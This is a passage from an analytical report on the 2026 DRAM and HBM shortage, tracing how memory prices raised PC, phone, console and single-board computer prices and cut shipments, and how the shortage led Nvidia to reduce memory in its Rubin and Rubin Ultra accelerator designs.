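| Acer and Asus | Planned to pass on higher memory costs | Early 2026 |
| Apple | Higher prices for several Macs, including its budget laptop, the MacBook Neo | By mid-2026 |
| Schenker | Higher prices for XMG laptops | Late September 2026 |
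| Framework | Higher prices for some DDR5 memory | November 2026 |

IDC's *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026) forecast in June that the average PC would sell for 17% more in 2026 than in 2025.

### From the price of memory to the price of a laptop

In late 2025 Chen put memory at 8–10% of what a PC maker spends on parts. If a laptop's parts cost $600 and memory is 9% of that, the memory costs $54. At five times the price it costs $270, so the parts bill rises by $216, or 36%. More generally,

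rise in parts cost = memory's share × (price multiple − 1) = 0.09 × (5 − 1) = 0.36.

A fivefold increase in memory prices is realistic for the year to September 2026. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) found that 32-gigabyte DDR5 kits had risen by 363% on average, to 4.6 times their earlier price, and that Schenker's costs had risen even more.

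Suppose the laptop sells for $900. If the maker adds only the extra $216, the price rises by 24%, to $1,116. To keep its gross margin at a third of the selling price, the maker has to raise the price by the full 36%, to $1,224.

Several things can reduce or delay the actual increase. The table shows how much the same $600 parts bill would rise in different cases.

| Case | Cost of memory | Rise in parts bill |
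|---|---|---|
| Five times the price, all memory bought at the new price | $270 | $216 (36%) |
| Five times the price, half the memory bought earlier at the old price | $162 | $108 (18%) |
| Five times the price, half as much memory in the laptop | $135 | $81 (13.5%) |
| Six times the price, all memory bought at the new price | $324 | $270 (45%) |

Old stock and supply contracts had already reduced the effect of the first price increases. DRAM prices rose by 30–50% between the third quarter of 2025 and the middle of the fourth. Memory made up 8–10% of the parts bill, so this should have added 2.4–5% to the cost of a PC, but Chen reported an increase of only 2–3%. The protection is temporary because the stock runs out and most contracts eventually reset their prices.

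Laptop makers also save money by installing less memory. In late 2025 they planned to keep entry-level models at 8 gigabytes. In October 2026, *RAM prices are crazy high* (James, 2026) blamed the shortage for the survival of 8-gigabyte laptops and advised readers not to buy one. Some PC makers were designing cheap models with extra memory slots so that owners could add more later. When a laptop comes with less memory, its sticker price understates the increase because the customer gets a less capable machine.

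SSDs and processors are also pushing up the cost of laptops. In March, TrendForce estimated that a laptop that sold for $900 in early 2025 would have to cost nearly 40% more for the brand and its retailers to keep their margins. By the third quarter, TrendForce put the necessary increase at about 80%. This calculation includes DRAM, SSDs and processors, which together had risen from 45% of the parts bill to 68%.

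These shares allow a rough check of the 80% increase. If the remaining parts still cost the same, their share of the bill has fallen from 55% to 32% because the total has grown to 55 ÷ 32 = 1.72 times its earlier size, a 72% increase. If the remaining parts had become about 5% more expensive, the total would be up by 80%, which fits Schenker's experience.

IDC's 17% is much lower than TrendForce's 80%, but the two measure different things. IDC forecast the average price over all of 2026, including the early months when makers still had plenty of cheap stock, and its figure also reflects which models people buy. TrendForce calculated what one particular laptop would have to cost in the third quarter for its maker to keep its early-2025 margin. Competition also held some prices down, and IDC expected the MacBook Neo to keep some other cheap laptops on the market.

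### PC shipments in 2026

IDC counts a PC as shipped when its maker delivers it to a distributor, a shop or a final customer. So when shops stock up early, shipments rise and later fall, even if sales to customers stay steady.

The figures for 2026 follow this pattern. The first comes from Ubrani and Bouchard (2026), the second from IDC's *Historical*, and the third-quarter result from IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). The second-quarter total is calculated from IDC's October release, which revised that quarter's fall from 4.9% to 3.8%.

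| Quarter | PCs shipped | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 76.4 million | +9.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 65.6 million | +3% |
| Q2 2026 | 69.0 million | –3.8% |
| Q3 2026 | 62.7 million | –20.1% |
| Q4 2026 (implied by IDC's forecast) | about 58 million | about –25% |

PC makers normally ship more in the third quarter than in the second, but in 2026 they shipped 9.1% fewer. IDC attributes this mainly to the early stocking. A separate count in EconoTimes' *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead* (2026) gives a lower total of 57 million but almost the same fall.

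In June IDC expected PC shipments to fall by 11.3% in 2026. By December it expected a fall of 13.9%, to 255 million, according to 新浪科技's *IDC：2026年全球PC出货量2.55亿台，同比下降13.9%* (2026). The fourth-quarter figure in the table is the 255 million minus shipments in the first three quarters, and is approximate because IDC revises its earlier results.

Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that IDC expects PC shipments to fall a further 11.2% in 2027, to about 226 million. IDC forecasts only a slight recovery in 2028, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

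The makers whose shipments grew fastest in late 2025 generally had the largest declines a year later. The next table shows changes in shipments from a year earlier. The second-quarter figures come from *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026), and the third-quarter figures come from *PC market plunges by 20% as pull-in hangover, supply constraints bite* (Gibson, 2026).

| Maker | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
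|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | +14.4% | –2.1% | –22.6% |
| HP | +12.1% | –9.0% | –30.9% |
| Dell | +18.2% | –5.0% | –25.0% |
| Apple | +0.2% | +10.1% | –11.3% |
| Asus | +10.9% | +0.2% | –8.6% |
| Others | +1.5% | –10.5% | –14.0% |

In July, IDC's Jean Philippe Bouchard expected the largest PC makers to take market share from smaller rivals because they could secure more memory. Instead, Lenovo, HP and Dell together lost 4.2 percentage points of market share in the third quarter. IDC thinks this was probably because distributors had already stocked up on their PCs. If so, their advantage may return once distributors have sold the extra PCs.

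PC revenue held up in the first half of 2026 even though shipments fell. Jitesh Ubrani, also of IDC, said in July that prices were rising faster than demand was falling. IDC's June forecasts of a 17% rise in prices and an 11.3% fall in shipments imply revenue growth of about 4% for 2026. With the lower shipments forecast in December, revenue would hardly change unless prices rose by more than 17%. TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026) attributes the higher earnings to sales of more expensive machines.

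### How much of the shortage was stockpiling

PC makers' stockpiles were probably too small to explain much of the shortage. In the first half of 2026, PC makers shipped 134.6 million PCs, almost as many as a year earlier. If shipments had fallen by 13.9%, as IDC expects for the full year, they would have shipped about 18 million fewer. At 16 gigabytes each, those 18 million PCs contain 288 million gigabytes of DRAM.

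For comparison, DRAM makers' revenue was $192.6 billion in the third quarter. Assume an average price of about $2 per gigabit, which is close to the HBM4 price and somewhat below the estimated contract price of DDR5. They would then have sold about 12 billion gigabytes, and the DRAM in the 18 million PCs would be 2.4% of that. This share is probably too high, because some customers bought early for their own use and because demand really was stronger before prices rose so far.

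PC makers also keep stocks of memory they have not yet installed. If all of them had added four weeks' worth, at 16 gigabytes per PC, they would have taken another 2.6% of one quarter's output. The two amounts come to about 5% of a quarter's output, spread over several quarters. That is not negligible in a market where shipments grew by only about 4% in a year, but it is small compared with the roughly 42% of DRAM that goes into server modules.

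Stockpiling by data centres could matter far more. If cloud companies and server makers added four weeks' worth of server modules to their stocks within a quarter, they would take 13% of that quarter's DRAM output (0.42 × 4 ÷ 13), five times as much as PC makers would take by adding four weeks' stock. The number of unused server modules is therefore the most important figure for estimating how much of the shortage came from stockpiling.

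Memory makers' inventories fell from 13–17 weeks of supply in late 2024 to 2–4 weeks in October 2025, according to TrendForce figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The makers had therefore shipped about 12 weeks' worth more than they produced, but the figures don't show whether customers installed those chips in servers or stockpiled them. Either way, the makers had little stock left when orders rose further that autumn, which helps explain why prices jumped so quickly.

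PC memory prices give some evidence that stockpiling by PC makers was not the main cause of the shortage. 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected prices to rise by 13–18% in the fourth quarter of 2026, although laptop shipments had fallen by 14% in the third quarter and were expected to fall by another 9% in the fourth. If stockpiling had been the main cause, prices should have weakened when PC makers built fewer laptops. But PC makers were still buying memory ahead for 2027, so their orders may have fallen much less than their shipments.

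Cancelled orders would be better evidence. If much of the demand was stockpiling or double ordering, buyers will cancel when they have enough, and lead times and contract prices will fall before new factories add much supply. Pritchard reports that TrendForce saw DRAM buying slow in November. That could be an early sign that buyers have enough, but it could also mean that buyers who still need memory can no longer afford it.

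## Phones, consoles and small device makers

Makers of phones, game consoles and small computers need the same kinds of DRAM and NAND flash as PC makers, but many order far less. The smallest can find it harder to get any memory than to pay for it. Raymond van Eck, chief executive of the Dutch phone maker Fairphone, told Reuters in September 2026 that a company without an allocation is out of the game, according to WinFuture's *Speicherkrise* (2026).

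### How allocation sorts buyers

Memory makers prefer customers that commit to large volumes years ahead. According to ZURB's *Samsung memory shortage gets worse in 2027 and lasts through 2028*, Samsung told investors that leading AI labs share their medium- and long-term demand forecasts with it to reserve supply, which lets Samsung favour buyers with multi-year contracts. A cloud company can afford a prepayment more easily than a firm that sells a few thousand phones. Han (2026) reported in *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts* that by July the shortage was also pushing other manufacturers into long-term contracts.

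Small phone makers order too little memory to matter much to manufacturers, so they usually buy from distributors at close to the spot price. A thousand phones with 8 gigabytes each need 8 terabytes of DRAM, which fits on three or four wafers, and factories usually process wafers in lots of 25. One AI server rack can hold six times as much DRAM as those thousand phones.

The laptop maker Framework cannot afford to build up a large stock. It places non-cancellable orders before it knows the final price, delivery date or quantity, according to 快科技's *没有配额就出局！内存荒持续至2027年* (2026). Purism, an American maker of privacy-focused phones and computers, was buying as few as five chips at a time in November and had turned to eBay, Pritchard reports.

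Apple doubled its inventory to $11.1 billion, but that figure covers all parts and finished products, so it does not show how much memory Apple holds. Despite the larger inventory, customers had to wait a month for a MacBook Air, according to ZURB.

Buyers on the open market may also get used chips. *Fabricantes de smartphones estão a usar memória RAM reciclada* (Tróia, 2026) reports that some phone makers knowingly put reconditioned memory into new phones. A workshop removes the chip from an old circuit board and gives it new solder balls so that it can go onto another board. Jolla, a small Finnish phone maker, tests samples from every delivery to make sure the chips are new.

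### Fairphone

Fairphone sells phones that owners can repair with a screwdriver. On 18 August 2026 it launched the Gen. 6+, its first phone with 12 gigabytes of DRAM, according to Telecompaper's *Fairphone updates Gen 6 phone with more memory, new processor* (2026). The previous year's Gen. 6 had 8 gigabytes, so Fairphone added memory while many other makers were reducing it.

Van Eck explained Fairphone's approach in a company blog post, *Defying RAMageddon with the new Fairphone* (2026). Fairphone avoided the cost of a physical redesign by keeping the casing and the 12 replaceable parts of the Gen. 6, and spent the savings on more memory and a faster processor. Van Eck also credited long relationships with suppliers, some of which like to be associated with repairable and fairly made phones, and criticised companies that respond to the shortage by cutting specifications or quietly raising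 prices. The post was written to sell the phone, and it does not identify any memory supplier or include contract terms.

Three months later Fairphone raised its own European prices by €100. Simons (2026) reports in *Fairphone Gen 6, Gen 6 Plus get a price hike* that the company told Android Authority memory costs were the only reason. Brecher found in *Fairphone 6+ wird wegen DRAM-Krise deutlich teurer* that the American price of the Gen. 6+ stayed at $649 and that some European shops were still selling both phones at the old prices.

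| Date | Gen. 6 (8 GB) | Gen. 6+ (12 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2025 | €599 | – |
| February 2026 | €549 | – |
| August 2026 | €599 | €649 |
| December 2026 | €699 | €749 |

Fairphone's increase is 15–17% over its August prices, but the Gen. 6 cost 27% more in December than in February. WinFuture wrote in mid-September that Fairphone had not raised its prices, although the company had already ended the February discount.

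A rough calculation suggests that Fairphone had delayed passing on part of the rise in memory costs. Twelve gigabytes (96 gigabits) would have cost about $62 at the late-2025 contract price of DDR5 and $227 at the estimated price for the third quarter of 2026, though these figures are only a guide because phone memory is priced separately. TrendForce's forecast for the fourth quarter would add another $23–34. Fairphone's €100 price increase, about €83 excluding Dutch sales tax, is far more than that, so the company was probably still using cheaper memory in August or accepting a lower margin. Its supplier relationships may have secured the chips but did not prevent a price increase for long.

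### Raspberry Pi and Jolla

The British company Raspberry Pi makes small, cheap computers for hobbyists, schools and industry. It first raised the prices of some Raspberry Pi 4 and 5 boards in December 2025, partly to help secure memory for 2026. It also introduced a $45 Raspberry Pi 5 with only 1 gigabyte of memory. In February, after the cost of some parts had more than doubled within a quarter, it raised the price of every Raspberry Pi 4 and 5 with at least 2 gigabytes, according to Raspberry Pi's *More memory-driven price rises* (2026). In April it raised prices again and added a 3-gigabyte Raspberry Pi 4 for $83.75.

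Raspberry Pi left its 2-gigabyte boards out of the April price increases, but in October it called this unsustainable and raised their prices by $12.50 (Eben Upton, chief executive, *Price increases for 2GB Raspberry Pi 4 and Raspberry Pi 5*, 2026). In November it raised the price of the 16-gigabyte Raspberry Pi 5 by $80 to $385, more than three times the launch price (James, *Why the Raspberry Pi 5 now costs three times its launch price*, 2026). Upton blamed a lack of alternative suppliers for 16-gigabyte DRAM, along with other component shortages (*Price rises for some 16GB Raspberry Pi products*, 2026).

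Because the company sells nearly the same board with different amounts of memory, the price of the memory is easy to estimate. At launch the 16-gigabyte Raspberry Pi 5 cost $120 and the 2-gigabyte version $50, so each extra gigabyte cost $5. In November they cost $385 and $77.50, which makes

(385 − 77.50) ÷ 14 = $22 per gigabyte.

This is 4.4 times the original price, close to the rise in the average price of DRAM over the year to the third quarter. It comes to $2.75 per gigabit, not far above the estimated contract price of DDR5, so Raspberry Pi may pay little more for its memory than much larger buyers. But the company does not pass on costs evenly. The price of the 16-gigabyte Compute Module 5, which is designed to be built into other products, rose by only $40, and the price of the Raspberry Pi 500+, a keyboard computer with the same amount of memory, did not rise.

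Jolla, which works on a much smaller scale, sells its Linux phone in batches and takes a refundable €99 deposit for each phone before production. According to its shop page, customers had ordered 910 of the 1,000 phones in the batch planned for September. The phone costs €649 with 8 gigabytes of memory, and another 4 gigabytes cost €50. The deposits help Jolla work out how much memory to buy, but they bring in at most €99,000 per thousand phones, too little to pay for a large stock of chips. Sami Pienimäki, Jolla's chief executive, does not expect normal supply before 2028.

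### Redesigning a device

| Choice | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Install less memory | The device is slower with several apps open and may become outdated sooner | Raspberry Pi 4 with 3 GB |
| Use another memory type | The processor must support it, and the circuit board usually has to change | MSI laptop with DDR4 or DDR5 |
| Approve several chips or suppliers | Each one needs testing, and some need a second board | Jolla, Raspberry Pi |
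| Use sockets instead of soldered chips | Sockets take up space and can limit speed | Framework laptops |
| Write leaner software | It takes engineers' time, and apps from other companies still need memory | Android Go, for phones with little memory |
| Delay or cancel the product | The maker loses sales and may have wasted its development costs | CMF Phone 3 Pro |

Switching a device to another type of memory helps only if that type is easier to get, and DDR4 was scarce too. Designing the device to work with either type is safer because the maker can buy whichever is available.

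Jolla did something similar with two versions of its main circuit board, one for a package that combines DRAM and storage and the other for separate chips. Such a redesign is much harder for a small company to afford. If a second board costs €100,000 to develop and test, for example, it adds €10 to each phone in a run of 10,000, but only one cent in a run of 10 million.

Memory sockets let customers install their own memory. Framework, for example, can sell a laptop even when it has no memory to put in it, because buyers can reuse modules from older machines. Phones have no room for such modules, and phone makers often stack the DRAM directly on the processor to save space and power.

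For some devices, the cheapest solution is software that needs less memory. A Raspberry Pi that records the temperature in a greenhouse does not need 16 gigabytes, and Upton advises customers to check how much they really require. In *DRAM pricing is killing the hobbyist SBC market*, Geerling, a developer who tests small computers, describes going further and using more microcontrollers, simple chips that run a small program with very little memory. He also found that memory made up most of the cost of a board at the manufacturers he had asked, and that far fewer new boards were coming out.

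CMF, the budget brand of the British phone company Nothing, cancelled its Phone 3 Pro, according to Johnston (2026) in *AI is officially starting to kill budget phones*. In *Could AI Memory Demand Wipe Out Budget Phones?*, Lilly (2026) warns that budget phones could face severe shortages and lower specifications in 2027.

### Cheap phones, iPhones and consoles

Memory can make up almost 60% of the parts cost of a phone that sells for about $400, van Eck said, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*. This seems high for a typical phone. Memory used to account for 10–15% of a phone's cost, according to an industry commentary in IT Brief UK. If memory started at 15% and its price rose fivefold while other parts' prices stayed the same, its share would reach 47%. The same rise would bring it to 60% if it had started at about 23%, which is plausible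 for a cheap phone with plenty of memory. The total parts cost would then have nearly doubled.

Makers of expensive phones have more room to absorb higher memory costs. Li (2026), in *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers*, found a widening gap between premium brands and makers that rely on cheap devices. But SK Group's chairman, Chey, said in August that even Apple had been forced to raise its prices, according to 中新经纬's *SK掌门人：明年大概率是史上最严重的“存储芯片荒* (2026). iPhone price increases were to follow those for Macs and iPads, according to a WinFuture headline in September.

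Console makers have fewer choices than phone makers because they cannot reduce the memory in a console already on sale, which existing games depend on. They can raise the price, accept a lower margin or postpone the next model. In February Tech Brew's *The great RAM grab has begun* (2026) reported that Sony might delay its next PlayStation until 2029 and that Nintendo's Switch 2 might become more expensive. Nintendo later scheduled a price rise for September, according to HotHardware (2026). The Switch 2 has 12 gigabytes of DRAM, like the Fairphone Gen. 6+. At the same estimated contract prices, that memory cost about $165 more in the third quarter of 2026 than in late 2025, over a third of the console's American launch price of $450. Nintendo may well pay less under its own contracts.

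### Phone shipments

In February 2026 Counterpoint expected phone shipments to fall by 12.4% that year. Pan and Hall report in *Global smartphone market faces record annual decline as chip crunch worsens* that on 1 June Counterpoint lowered its forecast to a fall of 13.9%, to 1.08 billion phones, which would be the steepest annual decline on record. They also report that the Iran war had worsened the chip shortage and that cheap phones were affected most. Reuters was still using the June forecast in mid-September.

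The forecast implies that makers shipped about 1.25 billion phones in 2025 and would ship 174 million fewer in 2026. Revenue should hold up better. IT Brief UK cites an IDC forecast that the average phone would cost 14% more in 2026 while shipments fell by as much as 13%. Together these give

1.14 × 0.87 = 0.99,

so phone makers would take in almost as much money as in 2025, though much of it would go to the memory makers.

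The 174 million missing phones free only a small share of DRAM supply. At 6 gigabytes each, they would have used about a billion gigabytes. DRAM makers sold an estimated 12 billion gigabytes in the third quarter, based on their revenue. At that rate, the phones would have used roughly 2% of a year's output.

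## Memory as a limit on AI data centres and accelerator designs

AI companies outbid phone and PC makers for memory in 2026 but still could not get all they wanted. By August, Nvidia was testing versions of its next accelerator with much less HBM than it had announced.

### Finding the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the only input that would raise output if there were more of it. Suppose a cloud company wants to install as many Rubin GPUs, Nvidia's newest generation of accelerators, as it can. It has 100 megawatts of electricity, enough for 40,000 of these GPUs by Nvidia's figure. The other numbers in the table are invented.

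| Input | Enough for | With a third less HBM per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 30,000 GPUs | 45,000 GPUs |
| Electricity | 40,000 GPUs | 40,000 GPUs |
| Packaged processors | 45,000 GPUs | 45,000 GPUs |
| Finished buildings | 50,000 GPUs | 50,000 GPUs |
| GPUs the company can run | 30,000 | 40,000 |

At first, the supply of HBM limits how many GPUs the company can run. If each GPU needs a third less HBM, the company can run 10,000 more of them, at which point electricity becomes the limit.

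Memory appears to have limited at least one Nvidia product more than processors or packaging did. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reports that memory makers, in their early plans for 2027, allotted Nvidia only about 60% of the LPDDR it needed. Nvidia halved the memory on each Vera Rubin module to ship more modules. If the 60% refers to the original design, the same memory is now enough for 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 times as many modules as planned. The change would not have helped if Nvidia had been short of processors, or if TSMC had lacked the capacity to package them, as it did in 2023 and 2024.

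Ordinary servers give similar evidence, since general-purpose processors had become easier to get by September while server memory was still short.

Electricity is harder to compare with memory. In *Liquid cooling aside, AI memory and storage are the bottleneck*, Anthony (2026) reports that Hao Zhong, chief executive of ScaleFlux, which sells controllers for memory and storage, ranked memory and storage as the next bottleneck now that liquid cooling can handle the power density of AI servers. But power density concerns the heat in each rack, and a site with good cooling may still be unable to get enough electricity from the grid.

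Getting finished chips into service takes time too. Testing traditionally takes six to nine months, but Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has shortened it, partly by matching its test capacity to the number of machines it installs, according to 赵颖 (2026), in *内存瓶颈难破？AI芯片行业正通过“解耦内存”提速*. Some companies may also have had more computing capacity than they needed. Yang and Li mention reports in July that Meta was looking to sell its excess.

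### The AI Infra Summit

Memory was a main subject at the AI Infra Summit, held in Santa Clara, California, from 15 to 17 September 2026. The organisers expected more than 8,000 people (권, 2026, *삼성·SK하이닉스 美 'AI 인프라 서밋' 출격…LA선 젠슨 황·나델라 뜬다*). Micron, Microsoft and AMD were due to share a panel on the "memory wall", the gap between how fast processors can calculate and how fast memory can supply them with data.

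The table draws on Albertson's *Full speed ahead* (2026), 李佳's *当AI进入工作流，“关键瓶颈”不止于算力，还在存储和网络创新* (2026), which summarises notes by the bank Citi, and 赵颖, who relays notes by Bank of America.

| Speaker | Statement | What the employer sells |
|---|---|---|
| In Dong Kim, Samsung | Demand for running models may grow about 100-fold, and demand for training about threefold | Memory |
| SK Hynix | High-bandwidth flash would hold about 10 times as much as HBM | Memory |
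| Dave Lazovsky, Marvell | The KV cache can outgrow HBM, so servers must reload data from slower memory or calculate it again | Chips that connect and extend memory |
| Tony Pialis, Qualcomm | Tokens per watt is the new key metric | AI chips, including a design with memory on top of the processor |
| Peter DeSantis, Amazon | Most computing will go into running models, and the main strength of Amazon's Trainium chip is its memory bandwidth for the money | Cloud computing on its own chips |
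| Hasan Siraj, Broadcom | Ethernet networks can cut costs over five years by more than 30% | Network chips |

Most of these speakers recommended something their employer sells. DeSantis was promoting Trainium, but is still the most useful source on memory, because Amazon buys it in huge quantities and gains nothing from a high price.

The summit's figure for growth in the size of AI models is certainly out of date. According to 赵颖, models grow about 240-fold every two years, while memory bandwidth and capacity only double. At that rate, models would have grown from GPT-3's 175 billion weights in 2020 to more than two quintillion by 2026, but the largest model in Nvidia's comparisons for Rubin has 10 trillion. The figure for memory is about right. Since Nvidia's H100 of 2022, which had 80 gigabytes of HBM and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, capacity has grown 1.9-fold every two years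 and bandwidth 2.4-fold.

### Capacity and bandwidth

An accelerator's memory capacity determines how large a model it can hold and how many users' caches fit beside it, while memory bandwidth determines how quickly the processor can read the model and caches.

A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 and can read 19.2 terabytes per second. Llama 3.1 70B takes up 70 gigabytes if its operator stores each weight in one byte instead of two. All its weights are active, which means that the processor uses every one of them for every token. For a single user with a short text, the highest possible rate is therefore

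19,200 GB per second ÷ 70 GB = 274 tokens per second.

Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B has 235 billion weights but uses only about 22 billion for each token. At one byte per weight, a memory bandwidth of 19,200 gigabytes per second limits it to about 873 tokens per second (19,200 ÷ 22). All 235 gigabytes of weights still have to fit into memory.

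A GPU can serve many users together by reading the weights once and generating one token for each user, but it also has to read every user's cache. With Llama 3.1 70B, the cache for a text of 32,000 tokens takes 5.2 gigabytes at one byte per number, so 41 caches fit in memory beside the weights. Reading the weights and all 41 caches takes about 15 milliseconds, so each user gets 67 tokens per second, for a total of about 2,760.

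The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of memory and bandwidth. Nvidia originally gave Rubin's bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, and 192 gigabytes is the least memory that it reportedly tested in the next accelerator.

| HBM | Bandwidth | Users | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 41 | 77 | 3,170 |
| 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 41 | 67 | 2,760 |
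| 192 GB | 22 TB/s | 23 | 115 | 2,650 |
| 192 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 23 | 101 | 2,320 |

Removing a third of the memory lowers total output by only 16%, and 15% more bandwidth makes up for most of that loss. The loss is much larger if the model fills more of the memory. Llama 3.1 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the same cut then roughly halves output.

A faster processor would hardly help in any of these cases. The calculations for 2,760 tokens per second need less than 5% of the 8-bit arithmetic speed that Nvidia lists. William Blair notes that expensive computing units sit idle when bandwidth is insufficient.

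When a GPU processes a long prompt, however, it can handle thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights, so its calculation speed is the limit and much of the HBM's bandwidth goes unused. In 2025 Nvidia announced a chip for this task, the Rubin CPX, with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, a type of memory that SemiAnalysis says costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM. Nvidia now lists five types of rack for its Vera Rubin platform, and none of them is for the CPX.

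### Less memory for Rubin Ultra

Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, in the second half of 2027. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in 2025 that each GPU would have a terabyte of HBM4E in 16 stacks. Wccftech later reported that Nvidia planned to use stacks of 12 chips instead of 16 because of yield problems at Micron and SK Hynix, and that it was replacing the package of four processor chiplets with a package of two.

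Liu reported in *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea* (The Information, August 2026) that Nvidia was considering even less memory. According to 财联社's *英伟达据称测试降配版Rubin Ultra GPU，HBM短缺下芯片厂商如何破局？* (2026), Nvidia had tested at least three versions of its Rubin Ultra GPU with reduced HBM within a few weeks. TrendForce listed three alternatives to the stacks of 12 HBM4E chips.

The next table shows what makes up the reported capacities. An HBM4 chip holds 3 gigabytes and an HBM4E chip holds 4. The stack counts in the last four rows are inferred from the capacities.

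| Version of Rubin Ultra | Stacks | Chips per stack | GB per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in 2025 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 1,024 GB |
| With shorter stacks | 16 | 12 | 4 | 768 GB |
| With two processor chiplets | 8 | 12 | 4 | 384 GB |
| Alternative: HBM4, 12 chips | 8 | 12 | 3 | 288 GB |
| Alternative: HBM4E, 8 chips | 8 | 8 | 4 | 256 GB |
| Alternative: HBM4, 8 chips | 8 | 8 | 3 | 192 GB |

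Part of the 81% fall from 1,024 to 192 gigabytes comes from dividing one large accelerator into two smaller ones. Memory per processor chiplet would fall by 63%, from 256 to 96 gigabytes, which is a third less than the 144 gigabytes per chiplet in the ordinary Rubin.

Nvidia has not confirmed any of these versions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* quotes Nvidia as saying "our roadmap is intact", but the company was replying to an earlier report that the Rubin Ultra rack would not arrive until 2028. In early September, Wang's *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (2026) described a move to stacks of eight chips. According to 财联社's *内存砍下的成本给网络！机构给英伟达Rubin Ultra降配算了一笔账* (2026), SemiAnalysis went further and treated the 192-gigabyte version as decided.

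Explanations for the cut differ. TrendForce attributes it to supply. It expects a general DRAM shortage in 2027 to limit the wafers available for HBM, and says HBM4E may not pass its tests in time. In October, SK Hynix also blamed short supply for customers' moves from stacks of 12 chips to stacks of 8, though it has an interest in that explanation because its investors worry about falling demand. SemiAnalysis thinks the main reason is economic. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达Rubin Ultra缩水* relays its argument that shorter stacks use a third fewer DRAM chips for the same bandwidth, and that AI companies that run models need cheap bandwidth more than cheap capacity.

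These explanations are compatible. Shorter stacks stretch a limited supply of DRAM chips over 50% more GPUs. In the example with 70 gigabytes of weights, each GPU with 192 gigabytes produces 84% as many tokens as one with 288, so the same supply of HBM would yield

1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26

times as many tokens. With 140 gigabytes of weights, it would yield about a quarter fewer. The gain also requires 50% more processors, packaging and electricity. At Rubin's power use, 60,000 GPUs would need 150 megawatts instead of the 100 that 40,000 require.

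Li (2026) points out in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that cloud companies would therefore have to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models. A model that no longer fits on one GPU has to be split across several, which exchange data over a network while they generate each token.

### Rubin's lower bandwidth and rival designs

Rubin itself kept its planned 288 gigabytes of memory, the same as Nvidia's previous GB300 generation. But in October 2026 Nvidia reduced Rubin's stated memory bandwidth by 12.7%, from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second. According to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), Nvidia explained that the earlier figures were preliminary targets and the new ones were what the system sustains in volume production. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* notes that Nvidia did not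 say whether problems with HBM4 were the cause.

Earlier events make such problems plausible. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia asked for HBM4 that could send more than 11 gigabits per second over each connection. All three suppliers had to change their designs, which helped delay mass production to the end of the first quarter of 2026 at the earliest, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26* (2026). Strong sales of the previous generation, Blackwell, also led Nvidia to postpone Rubin. I-Connect007's *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition* had reported TrendForce's view that Nvidia might give up the faster memory if it was too scarce, cost too much or used too much power.

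With eight stacks of 2,048 connections each, 19.2 terabytes per second works out at

19.2 × 10¹² × 8 bits ÷ (8 × 2,048) = 9.4 gigabits per second

for each connection, well below what Nvidia had asked for. Slower HBM4 is easier to make, so Nvidia can accept more of its suppliers' output at this speed. The lower figure could also reflect heat or power limits elsewhere in the system.

In January 2026, by contrast, AMD promised 432 gigabytes of HBM4 for its current-generation MI455X, up from 288 gigabytes of HBM3E in the MI355X of 2025 and 50% more than Rubin has. Google's Ironwood chip has 192 gigabytes. TrendForce reported in August that several cloud companies, which it did not name, were considering less HBM for the next generation of their own AI chips.

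### Memory's share of the cost

Estimates of memory's share of the cost of an Nvidia system range from 26% to 40%. Morgan Stanley estimates that memory accounts for $2 million of the $7.8 million cost of a Vera Rubin rack, or 26%, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. TrendForce cites an estimate of 29% without the cut in LPDDR, and says Nvidia would prefer 20%. SemiAnalysis put the share at 40% for Rubin Ultra as originally planned.

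The research firm Bernstein expects HBM4 to reach $53 per gigabyte by 2027, or $6.63 per gigabit, which is above the top of TrendForce's forecast range. At that price, the 20.7 terabytes in one rack would cost $1.1 million.

High prices can slow data centre construction even when memory is available. If memory makes up 26% of a rack's cost and memory prices double, the rack costs 26% more, and a fixed budget buys 21% fewer racks. The largest cloud companies have responded mainly by raising their budgets, though part of the extra money only covers the higher prices. TrendForce found that cloud companies and server makers also saved on memory in the first half of 2026 by putting smaller modules into their servers.

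Cutting HBM does not save as much as it seems. SemiAnalysis expects the smaller Rubin Ultra to reduce memory from 40% to 28% of the total cost, while the network between GPUs rises from 4% to 12% because optical links replace copper between racks. If everything else costs the same, the total falls from 100 to

56 ÷ (1 − 0.28 − 0.12) = 93.

The buyer saves only about 7%, because the network absorbs around half of what the smaller memory saves.

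### Ways to use less memory

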